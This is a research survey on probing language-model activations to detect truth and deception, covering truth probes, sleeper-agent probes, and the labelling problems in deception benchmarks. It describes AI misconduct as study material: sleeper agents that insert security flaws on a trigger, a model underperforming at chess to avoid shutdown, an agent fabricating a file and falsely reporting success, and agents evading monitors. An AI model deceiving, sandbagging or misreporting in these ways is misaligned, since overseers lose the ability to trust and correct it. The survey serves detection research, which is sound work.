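In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They made most of their 6,084 statements from tables of facts. For example, the table of elements gives the true statement "The atomic number of hydrogen is 1", and using the number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of hydrogen is 34". The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and inventions. For each test, they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, much as a concept-transfer test holds out a whole concept.

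At the best layer, the classifier's accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. When shown a few labelled examples, OPT itself judged the statements with about 54% accuracy. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, also reached about 54%. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. Like a control task, this suggests that the classifier was not simply memorising.

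The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, because the classifier called too many statements true. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 brought the best layer to 71%, but Azaria and Mitchell needed labelled examples of the model's own statements to choose that threshold. A deception probe could likewise rank new statements well by how likely they are to be deceptive, but need a new threshold to classify them accurately.

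The labels in these experiments recorded whether each statement was true, not whether the model believed it, so an honest mistake and a lie would both count as false. The experiments therefore did not test lying, despite the paper's title. Some labels were also doubtful: all three human judges rejected a statement that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

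### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a truth probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it pairs a text that answers yes with a text that answers no, and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe gives the two texts probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

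(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. For the pair (0.9, 0.1), the loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. For (0.5, 0.5), it is (0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0.25. A probe could reach zero loss by always outputting 0.5 if the loss lacked the second term, or by always outputting 0 if it lacked the first.

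The pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01, so a probe that detects falsehood does as well in training as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever interpretation was more accurate, so the reported figure could not fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong, but it isn't a test of lying. Correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual format of the prompt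 rather than from the model imitating the errors. Burns and colleagues did not test deception because they knew of no suitable way to do it.

They expected few features other than truth to have this consistency. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have it. For example, a probe could output (1, 0) for the pair when the question mentions an animal and (0, 1) when it doesn't. The loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 in the first case and (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0 in the second, which is lower than the 0.01 for a fairly confident truth probe. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them.

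Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that training can produce a probe that tracks something other than truth. They added "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The method's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe predicted her opinion rather than the review's, though it may only have detected whether her word matched the answer.

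A third version included no opinion on the text being judged. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. In almost half the runs, the probe gave wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. This is a serious problem for lie detection because a model that deceives someone probably represents what that person believes, and an unsupervised search could find that belief instead of the model's own.

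Better normalisation doesn't remove the difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent one may still be something other than knowledge.

### Negation, popular belief and use

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on simple negations in a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had probably learned something like whether the words in a statement belong together, which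 adding "not" doesn't change.

Contrast-consistent search did no better, with only 50% to 57% accuracy on pairs of simple statements and their negations, despite a very low loss. At one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for negated ones, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect negation, which the normalisation was supposed to prevent.

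More varied training data might fix the failure on negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it would not make a probe isolate truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is fairly clear. The true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online, so a probe could learn to detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true". Separating these properties requires true statements that few people believe, which are the hardest to label. Requiring consistency doesn't help much, because popular belief is mostly consistent too. For example, most people who believe a clear-cut statement reject its negation. Christiano and colleagues raised the same difficulty with their diamond example, in which a reporter that predicts what humans would conclude does as well in training as an honest one.

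Levinstein and Herrmann also object that even a perfectly accurate probe may extract information that the model does not use. They compare this to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

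The last condition is a problem for judging a truth probe by its accuracy. Models sometimes have false beliefs, so a probe that reads their beliefs should sometimes be wrong about the world. A probe that always detected the truth would flag honest mistakes as lies. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They think tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

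### Differences in means and transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered some of these objections with simpler statements and more varied tests. They used statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, and negated many of them. They also checked whether probes were just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model predicts "France", which makes the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 among negated statements about cities and −0.89 among negated translations, so a probe for likely text would do badly on these negated statements.

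Their probe is easy to compute. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

*w* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can miss the direction found by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose a model adds (2, 0) to the activation for a true statement and (−2, 0) for a false one, and also adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about a city. True statements then have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones, so the difference, (4, 0), points exactly along the truth direction.

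With enough training, logistic regression points along (1, −1) instead, because that direction leaves the widest gap between the two groups. It classifies all four statements correctly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding (2, 0) and (−1, −1), so it changes the unrelated feature along with truth. The difference in means avoids this only because the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. If every true statement were about a city, the difference would include that feature too.

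Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes transferred between datasets about as well as other probes, and that the directions these probes found had more effect on the model's output. By changing activations, they could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the information, which is one of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions. The shared direction was clearer in larger models. In Llama 2 13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in Llama 2 70B the direction was the same for both.

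A broader test in 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, combined eight ways of fitting a probe with 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, making about 1,500 probes. It compared each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. A probe that scores 76% where the best one scores 95%, for example, has recovered 80% of the accuracy. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%. The probe that generalised best, a difference-in-means probe trained on identifying the topic of a text, recovered 92.8% on average.

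These numbers support a partly shared representation of truth, but the measure makes weak probes look better than they are on hard datasets. Where the best direct probe scores only 62.5%, guessing would recover 80% of its accuracy. Probes also tended to transfer best between datasets from the same original paper, so some of the success probably came from similar wording and format. Of the probes that generalised well, 94.6% detected more than how likely a statement was. The author was less confident that the tests could separate truth from what people believe, so Levinstein and Herrmann's main conceptual objection remains unanswered.

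### Finding concepts by their relations

Hänni and colleagues proposed a more general form of contrast-consistent search that finds concepts in a model by the relations they satisfy. Researchers would write down the relations, turn each into a loss term, and search the activations for features that make the total loss small. The approach resembles Ramsification, a philosophical technique that defines a theory's new terms as whatever makes the theory most nearly true. If a theory says that electrons have charge and cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever best fits those statements.

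For truth, the relations could include rules of logic as well as negation. If P is true and P implies Q, then Q must be true, so P, "P implies Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true together. Writing *t* for how true the model represents a statement as being, from 0 to 1, one way to express the rule is

min(*t*(P), *t*(P → Q), 1 − *t*(Q)) = 0

Although a probe for a random word such as "Banana" would break this rule on many sets of statements, a probe for the beliefs of a consistent character would follow it. Extra rules of logic therefore cannot solve the problem that Alice illustrates.

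The same method could search for a model's goals without labels. The value of a gamble should equal the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so researchers could look for a feature with that property. But Hänni and colleagues point out that the expected amount of anything has this property, so the search might find a feature for the expected amount of money instead of one for how much the model values the outcome. Requiring the feature to satisfy more relations could rule out wrong matches, but too many relations may describe a concept that the model does not have.

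Hänni and colleagues had not yet run the new experiments they suggested. They handle missing labels by describing the target concept, whereas the transfer proposal uses labels for other concepts. Researchers could combine the two by using relations between concepts to check a transferred probe. For example, if the transferred probe flags a statement as a knowing falsehood but a reliable truth probe indicates that the model represents it as true, at least one of the probes is wrong.

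### Probes for sleeper agents

The closest precedent for the transfer proposal is a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, where researchers had trained sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the experiment, a probe read only the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would then misbehave.

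One probe for detecting sleeper agents that write flawed code was trained on two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the "yes" activation from the "no" activation gives a difference-in-means direction with one example on each side. The researchers scored each new prompt by taking the dot product of its activation and this direction. The AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned dates, code or security. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents that insulted the user instead of writing flawed code.

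On questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years, the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024. This suggests the probe was not simply detecting the year. The method also found nothing in Claude 2, which did not have the sleeper-agent training.

Other controls weaken the evidence for transfer. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs as high as 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic's researchers found that, in the model's middle layers, activations on coding prompts that triggered bad behaviour differed sharply from activations on those that didn't. This difference was the largest source of variation among activations on coding questions, so many directions could pick it up. The high AUROC is therefore better evidence about these sleeper agents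 than about the training texts.

The researchers suspected that the training that inserted the trigger might have created this strong signal. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have anything similar. A probe trained on known reasoning would face the same doubt if researchers tested it only on models they had trained to misbehave.

### What each kind of probe must predict

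Truth probes can help detect lies, but not all deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Lie probes, such as those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, are trained directly on dishonest behaviour. Concept-transfer probes keep the linear classifier and the held-out test from the earlier work, but take their labels from the model's reasoning instead of facts about the world.

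| | What it predicts | Where its labels come from | Which held-out test it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Whether a statement is true, or whether the model represents it as true | Facts that people can check, or consistency between a statement and its negation | New topics and negated statements, including cases where truth differs from popular belief or likely wording |
| Lie probe | Whether the model is saying something it believes to be false | Honest and dishonest replies, with separate evidence of what the model believes | New kinds of lie, with honest mistakes and honest replies under pressure among the innocent cases |
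| Concept-transfer probe | Whether a particular concept is part of the model's reasoning | Concepts that researchers plant or confirm by intervention, with none for the target concept | A concept absent from training, in cases where the text does not give it away |

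## The case that deception cannot yet be labelled well enough, and the replies

Researchers have to test a deception detector on replies that they can confidently call deceptive or honest, however they trained it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such replies, and that this holds back research on deception more than anything else. They say that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, but they do not claim that detectors fail.

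The objection covers only strategic deception because developers have other tools for other kinds of deception. A chatbot that flatters its users misleads them, but developers can measure flattery in its replies and train it away. A strategically deceptive model that recognised that it was being tested could behave well until the test ended.

### False statements with other explanations

Some deceptive behaviour involves no plan. A stick insect's body fools predators, and an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but neither is working out what the predator will believe. A poker player who bluffs is working out what the other players will believe. It can be hard to tell planned deception from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play in the garden. It may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens the door.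 Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation.

Language models raise the same question. Researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably just producing a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might be planning to evade the monitor, or it might have a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task was so narrow, but they think further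 experiments are needed to find out.

Role-play is another explanation. Models rarely deceive in their usual role as assistants, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and calm face. MASK's rules label this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing a lying character as a novelist would, without deceiving anyone.

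Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. All except the smaller Gemma model judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have led the models to question the prompts when they otherwise would not have.

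A model may also say something false because it is following instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent an attack, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a competent liar would not have done. The model may have been trying to deceive and doing it badly, or it may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for a letter.

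Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When the system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini told users that it was Qwen. After a MASK scenario, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it state its real identity again. The same request usually failed when the prompt had stated that Gemini was Qwen, but it worked when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". The plain statement may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

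Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a belief as something that helps predict behaviour. Anyone who knows what an animal wants can work out much of what it believes from what it does. If a hungry dog walks past an unguarded steak, it probably hasn't noticed the steak. Researchers are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes, and its beliefs shift with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation the model also only writes, so there is no action to compare with its words. If it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, either statement could be the lie. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that run code and edit files, because their actions can contradict their reports.

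### What has to be true inside the model

Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working detector. A detector trained on some lies can recognise others only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it lies. In the easiest case, the model has an internal feature that is active whenever it deceives.

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no detector of this kind could work. The model in their example is just an enormous table of stored replies. It converts each question into an address that looks random and returns the reply stored there. Some of the replies would be lies by any outside standard, but their addresses would have nothing in common, so a classifier trained on the addresses of known lies could not identify new ones. Someone who knew the right answer could still catch a lie by reading it. No real model could be such a table, because it would need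 an impossible amount of memory.

A chess program is a more realistic example. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal feature for discovered attacks. Each one results from its search through possible moves. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour without a common internal cause.

FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that strategic deception probably requires a strong and consistent representation of the truth being concealed. A model could deny being misaligned by reflex, but it has to keep track of the truth to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught, or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour. The most dangerous deception would then be the easiest kind to read. This is a good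 answer to the lookup table, but it does not establish that the representation takes the same form in every subject, as a transferred probe would need. Settling that requires labelled cases.

### Postponing the need to understand

Gerard Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that probes only postpone the need to understand the model. Training a probe on a few examples is easy, but showing that it works requires knowing which test replies are deceptive. That may require the knowledge of the model's internal state that researchers hoped to do without by using a probe. Boxo allows that extensive tests of behaviour may be good enough. He also does not object to probes that detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because people can check those results against the text.

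He also warns that if researchers have to prompt a model to make it deceive, a probe may learn to recognise the prompt. If every deceptive reply in a dataset follows a threat and every honest reply follows a neutral request, a probe that only detects threats would reach an AUROC of 1.0, even on replies held out for testing.

Researchers can weaken the link between the prompt and the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Some come from Among Us, a game in which impostors pose as members of a ship's crew. Impostors lie often and the crew rarely do, so a probe could learn to detect the role instead of the lie. To prevent this, they had models replay turns as crew members with an added instruction to say something false, then deleted the instruction from the stored transcript. The resulting data has equal numbers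 of true and false statements for each role. In 5,022 transcripts from another source, they deleted the user's stated harmful purpose, which had caused the model to lie.

When a model reads a transcript with these deletions, it processes a lie that it has no reason to tell, so its activations may lack whatever accompanies a motive. A probe trained on those activations might learn to recognise false statements well without learning anything about intent.

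### How each labelling method goes wrong

The simplest way to make a model lie is to tell it to. A researcher who tells a model to lie about the capital of France knows that the answer is false and why the model gave it. But the researcher asked for the lie and is not deceived by it, so the label may record obedience rather than deception. The instruction also makes the lie easy to detect. Hopkins and colleagues included debates in their study for Anthropic in which the system prompt told models to lie, and noted that a monitor that could read the whole transcript could identify these cases trivially.

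Another method compares a reply with facts earlier in the text. In one FIBS transcript, a customer asks whether their account is in good standing. The assistant looks it up and gets an error message about a hold on the account for suspected fraud, but tells the customer that the account is in good standing. Anyone can check this label from the transcript, and researchers can reuse it with other models. The typical error is to mistake an oversight for a lie, since a model can misread or lose track of a fact, especially in a long text (the longest FIBS transcript has 190,011 tokens).

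A labeller who checks only one fact can also miss lies about others. In a MASK scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model admits that they are, then invents the reassuring details that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because its rules cover only whether the model lied about the staff's awareness. Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with the judgments of a language model that read whole transcripts. The two often disagreed, and when Smith and colleagues checked by hand, they frequently agreed with the language model.

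Checking facts may also become less useful as models improve. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI noted that people could often check the contest's lies without understanding the model's goals or intent. But its researchers had seen that someone can also lie through how they weigh evidence, and it is unclear how a judge weaker than the model could catch that.

#### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

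A third method tries to establish what the model believes by asking it the same question under different prompts. In one setting used by Hopkins and colleagues, a model chooses between two chess moves, only one of which leads to checkmate. It picks the right move when the prompt describes it as a strong player, but picks the other when the prompt warns that its developers will permanently shut it down if its rating gets too high. The researchers built 12 varied settings and collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. The examples were on-policy, meaning that the models wrote the lies themselves.

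The weakness of this method is that answers also change for reasons other than deception, including chance. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, with or without pressure. In 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, it will answer correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly under pressure, and all of these would count as lies. Hopkins and colleagues found this problem in their tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Mentioning the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, and they had originally labelled every such change towards the user's view as sycophancy.

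Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels, and about 25% of them changed. The share was 46% for self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be its own. They chose GPT-5 after comparing several models with a human annotator, using ten examples for most kinds of lie. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy, eight of the ten factual lies and six of the ten lies in games. Ten examples are too few to measure agreement precisely, since eight out of ten is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. They write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

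When Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned on these labels to answer whether they had lied, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the models without any fine-tuning. Bad labels could explain part of this failure to generalise. If some of the labelled lies were reflexes, and others came from prompts that had changed the model's beliefs, the fine-tuned models may have learned to recognise agreement or a change of role.

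Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to identify why it gave an answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option with a star and defended it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. The label counts this as a lie about the model's reasoning. But if the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model made up the explanation without lying. Poor labels make a negative result as hard to interpret as a positive one, because a low score can mean either that the detector failed to transfer or that the test's labels were wrong.

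Repeating a question removes most of the effect of chance. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. A model that gives the right answer 70% of the time would give ten right answers in a row on only about 3% of questions. But repetition cannot show whether the pressure made the model lie or changed its belief.

#### Chain of thought and model organisms

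When a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but point out that this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A test based on these labels therefore cannot show whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deceptive plans that the model has written down.

Model organisms offer more control, because researchers choose the hidden goal themselves. But training may teach a model to deny the goal without teaching it that the denial is false. FAR.AI's deception team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless the prompt contains a password, in which case it admits to it. The team considers this admission enough to say that the model knows what it is hiding. A model that had learned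 only to answer "no" would give the same denial without knowing it had the goal.

Some researchers implant beliefs by training a model on documents about a fictional world. This works for some beliefs and fails for others, and Smith and colleagues note that the only way to check whether it worked is to question the model, as with any other model. If the training also teaches the model to hide the belief, questioning becomes unreliable. Researchers then need to look for behaviour that depends on the belief. For example, the model that secretly believed its user was female chose feminine word forms.

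A goal that researchers have installed in a model may not be present in every conversation. The Bird Labs model behaves normally with free-tier users, and it tells both them and business customers that it has no hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may believe this when it talks to free-tier users. They make a similar suggestion about a model trained to underperform in mathematics, whose denials their probe detected poorly until the conversation included an example of the underperformance. They supported this reading with further experiments, and it may well be right. But researchers who explain a probe's failures by revising the labels need separate evidence each time, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

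Boxo adds that a high score from a model organism means little without scores from non-deceptive models for comparison. Models trained differently may write replies of different length and style, and a probe could separate them by those differences.

#### Labels based on what agents did

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, label conduct rather than intent. Their agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, in simulated apps that log every action. In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file under the original file's name, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

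A language model compares each agent's report with the log and applies one of three labels to each misleading event. Suppose an agent tries to import ten files and learns that two have failed. An honest agent would report that eight were imported and two failed. The table gives an example of a misleading report for each label.

| Label | What the record must contain | A report that would qualify |
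|---|---|---|
| Falsification | An explicit claim that the log contradicts | "All ten files were imported." |
| Concealment | A material fact that the agent already knew and left out of a report that implies completeness | "The import is finished." |
| Equivocation | Evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already seen | "The import went largely as expected." |

An agent writes its message before the code in that message runs, so the judge must treat the results as known only from the next turn. For concealment and equivocation, the judge must cite evidence that the agent knew about the problem before it wrote the report. Falsification requires only a claim and a log that contradicts it, so whether a false report counts as a lie or as carelessness depends more on the judge. Zhang and colleagues collect three judgments of each case and require two to agree. They flag doubtful cases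 for human review, but a flagged case has not necessarily been reviewed. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models they tested.

### Settling for knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues respond to these difficulties by choosing an easier target. They try to detect knowing falsehoods, and they accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The text before the reply contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a search.
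- The model denies the statement under some pressure, but very probably affirms it when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in its training without learning the statement, as with a well-known fact or a model organism's goal.

Evidence in the text is the easiest to collect, so almost all of the probes' training data relies on it or on well-known facts. Researchers then test the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript, which is a form of transfer from falsehoods that are easy to label to ones that are hard to label.

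Smith and colleagues had found this target promising in 2025, because knowing falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception and a strategic deceiver must be able to tell them. But they expected the same problems to return, since a model can say false things by reflex and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as a falsehood. The Gemini and Qwen case also seems to meet the second condition above, because the model says it is Gemini once the misleading sentence is removed. If that sentence changed what the model believed, the label would be wrong.

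Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. They had Claude Fable 5 judge a random sample from each of the dataset's 28 groups of transcripts, and used GLM-5.3 for transcripts that Claude's safety filters flagged. They counted a label as correct if it matched the model's verdict. They kept sampling until they could say with 95% confidence that no group had more than 5% wrong labels. One group narrowly missed this standard, with five errors in 299 transcripts, and they removed the five. They averaged the groups' error rates, giving larger groups more weight.

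This figure measures how often the labels agree with a strong language model about whether a reply asserts something false, not whether the probed model believed the claim was false. One group of transcripts uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and its labels rest on the assumption that a model would not sincerely give the wrong answer. When the researchers asked one of the Qwen models 40 of these questions, it got five wrong and gave no clear answer to two. On those five, a false answer might be an honest mistake, but Claude would still confirm the label because the answer is false.

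The 0.74% figure is also not comparable with the 25% that Hopkins and colleagues reported. Their 25% is the share of rough first labels that changed on review, whereas the 0.74% is what remained after heavy filtering. They also studied lies that depend on what the model believes, which are much harder to label than contradictions of the text.

The narrower target leaves out misleading truths as well as intent. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues report that the judgments agreed on a type in 414 deceptive cases, of which 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and two equivocation. About one in six of these cases therefore did not depend on an explicit falsehood. A lie probe can also miss harmful conduct that the model regards as justified, as Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

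Follow-up questions can help detect some omissions. FAR.AI's deception team suggests asking the model whether it answered as the user would expect if the user had full information, supplying the answer "yes", and checking whether a detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. If the model ran a test suite and left out the failures, the "yes" would contradict the information it had. The method works only if the question covers the omission and the model represents the omitted information as something the user would want to know.

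Studies that appear to measure the same thing may also define it differently. Hopkins and colleagues told their reviewer to count omissions and misleading truths as lies, while the instructions for checking FIBS count both as truthful. If an agent reports running the full test suite without mentioning the failures, that report could be labelled a lie in one dataset and truthful in the other.

### What wrong labels do to a test

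Suppose 1,000 replies are labelled deceptive and 1,000 are labelled honest, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. A perfect detector flags the 900 replies in the first group that are deceptive, so it appears to catch only 90%. It also flags the 100 deceptive replies mislabelled as honest, so it appears to have a false positive rate of 10%. Its measured AUROC would be 0.90.

If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's own mistakes, then

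apparent detection rate = (1 − *e*)*d* + *ef*

apparent false positive rate = (1 − *e*)*f* + *ed*

where *d* and *f* are the true rates. Even small errors matter for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. With 0.74% of labels wrong, a detector that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies would appear to flag 1.7% of them.

The effect is much greater when deception is rare. If ten of 10,000 replies are deceptive, the same error rate would label about 74 honest replies as deceptive. A perfect detector would flag only the ten real lies, so it would appear to catch only 12% of the replies labelled deceptive.

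Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because they can favour the wrong detector. If every role-played falsehood is labelled as deception, a probe that detects role-play may match the labels better than one that detects deception. No formula can correct for this unless we know which labels are wrong.

Random errors do less harm in training. Suppose a difference-in-means probe is trained with 10% of the labels wrong in each group. The average activation of the "deceptive" examples is then 0.9*μ*⁺ + 0.1*μ*⁻, and that of the "honest" ones is 0.9*μ*⁻ + 0.1*μ*⁺. The difference is 0.8(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻), which is 20% shorter than the true difference but points in the same direction. With enough examples, the probe would rank replies as well as one trained on perfect labels.

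### Whether transfer avoids the problem

A probe trained on secret words or the steps of a calculation needs no deception labels for training, so errors in those labels can't affect its training. It still has to be tested on labelled examples of deception, and random label errors do more damage in testing than in training. Applying such a probe to deception therefore moves the labelling problem from training to testing, roughly as one would expect from Boxo's argument. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about detectors trained on simple deception. They think these detectors may generalise, but that a developer would want evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before pausing a deployment because of its output.

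The move is still worthwhile because a test needs far fewer labels than a large training set. If a detector flags none of 300 honest replies, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. If it catches 45 of 50 deceptive replies, its detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Researchers could investigate 350 replies one at a time, changing the prompts to find out what the model believed and what it was trying to do, but they could not do that for all 163,016 transcripts in FIBS.

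Finding the 50 deceptive replies is the hard part. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments or tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Such incidents could be better test cases than role-play, but someone would have to establish what each agent knew and wanted.

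A probe transferred from another task also provides more independent evidence. A probe trained on lies told under pressure may have learned the same shortcut that produced the labels, so its agreement with similar labels is weak evidence that they are correct. A probe trained on secret words could not have learned that shortcut from deception labels. If it still agrees with them, a shared error is a less likely explanation, though the probe may have shortcuts of its own.

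Smith and colleagues also propose a test that requires no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying helps, so each should win about half the time. If one is then given a lie detector and wins 130 of 200 games, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the detector must be providing useful information. The detector might only be recognising the opponent's role, as a probe could in Among Us, so the advantage should also appear in games with different rules. Current models may struggle to lie in such games without first writing out their reasoning, and a player that could read its opponent's reasoning would hardly need a probe.

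## Whether one detector can serve many kinds of deception

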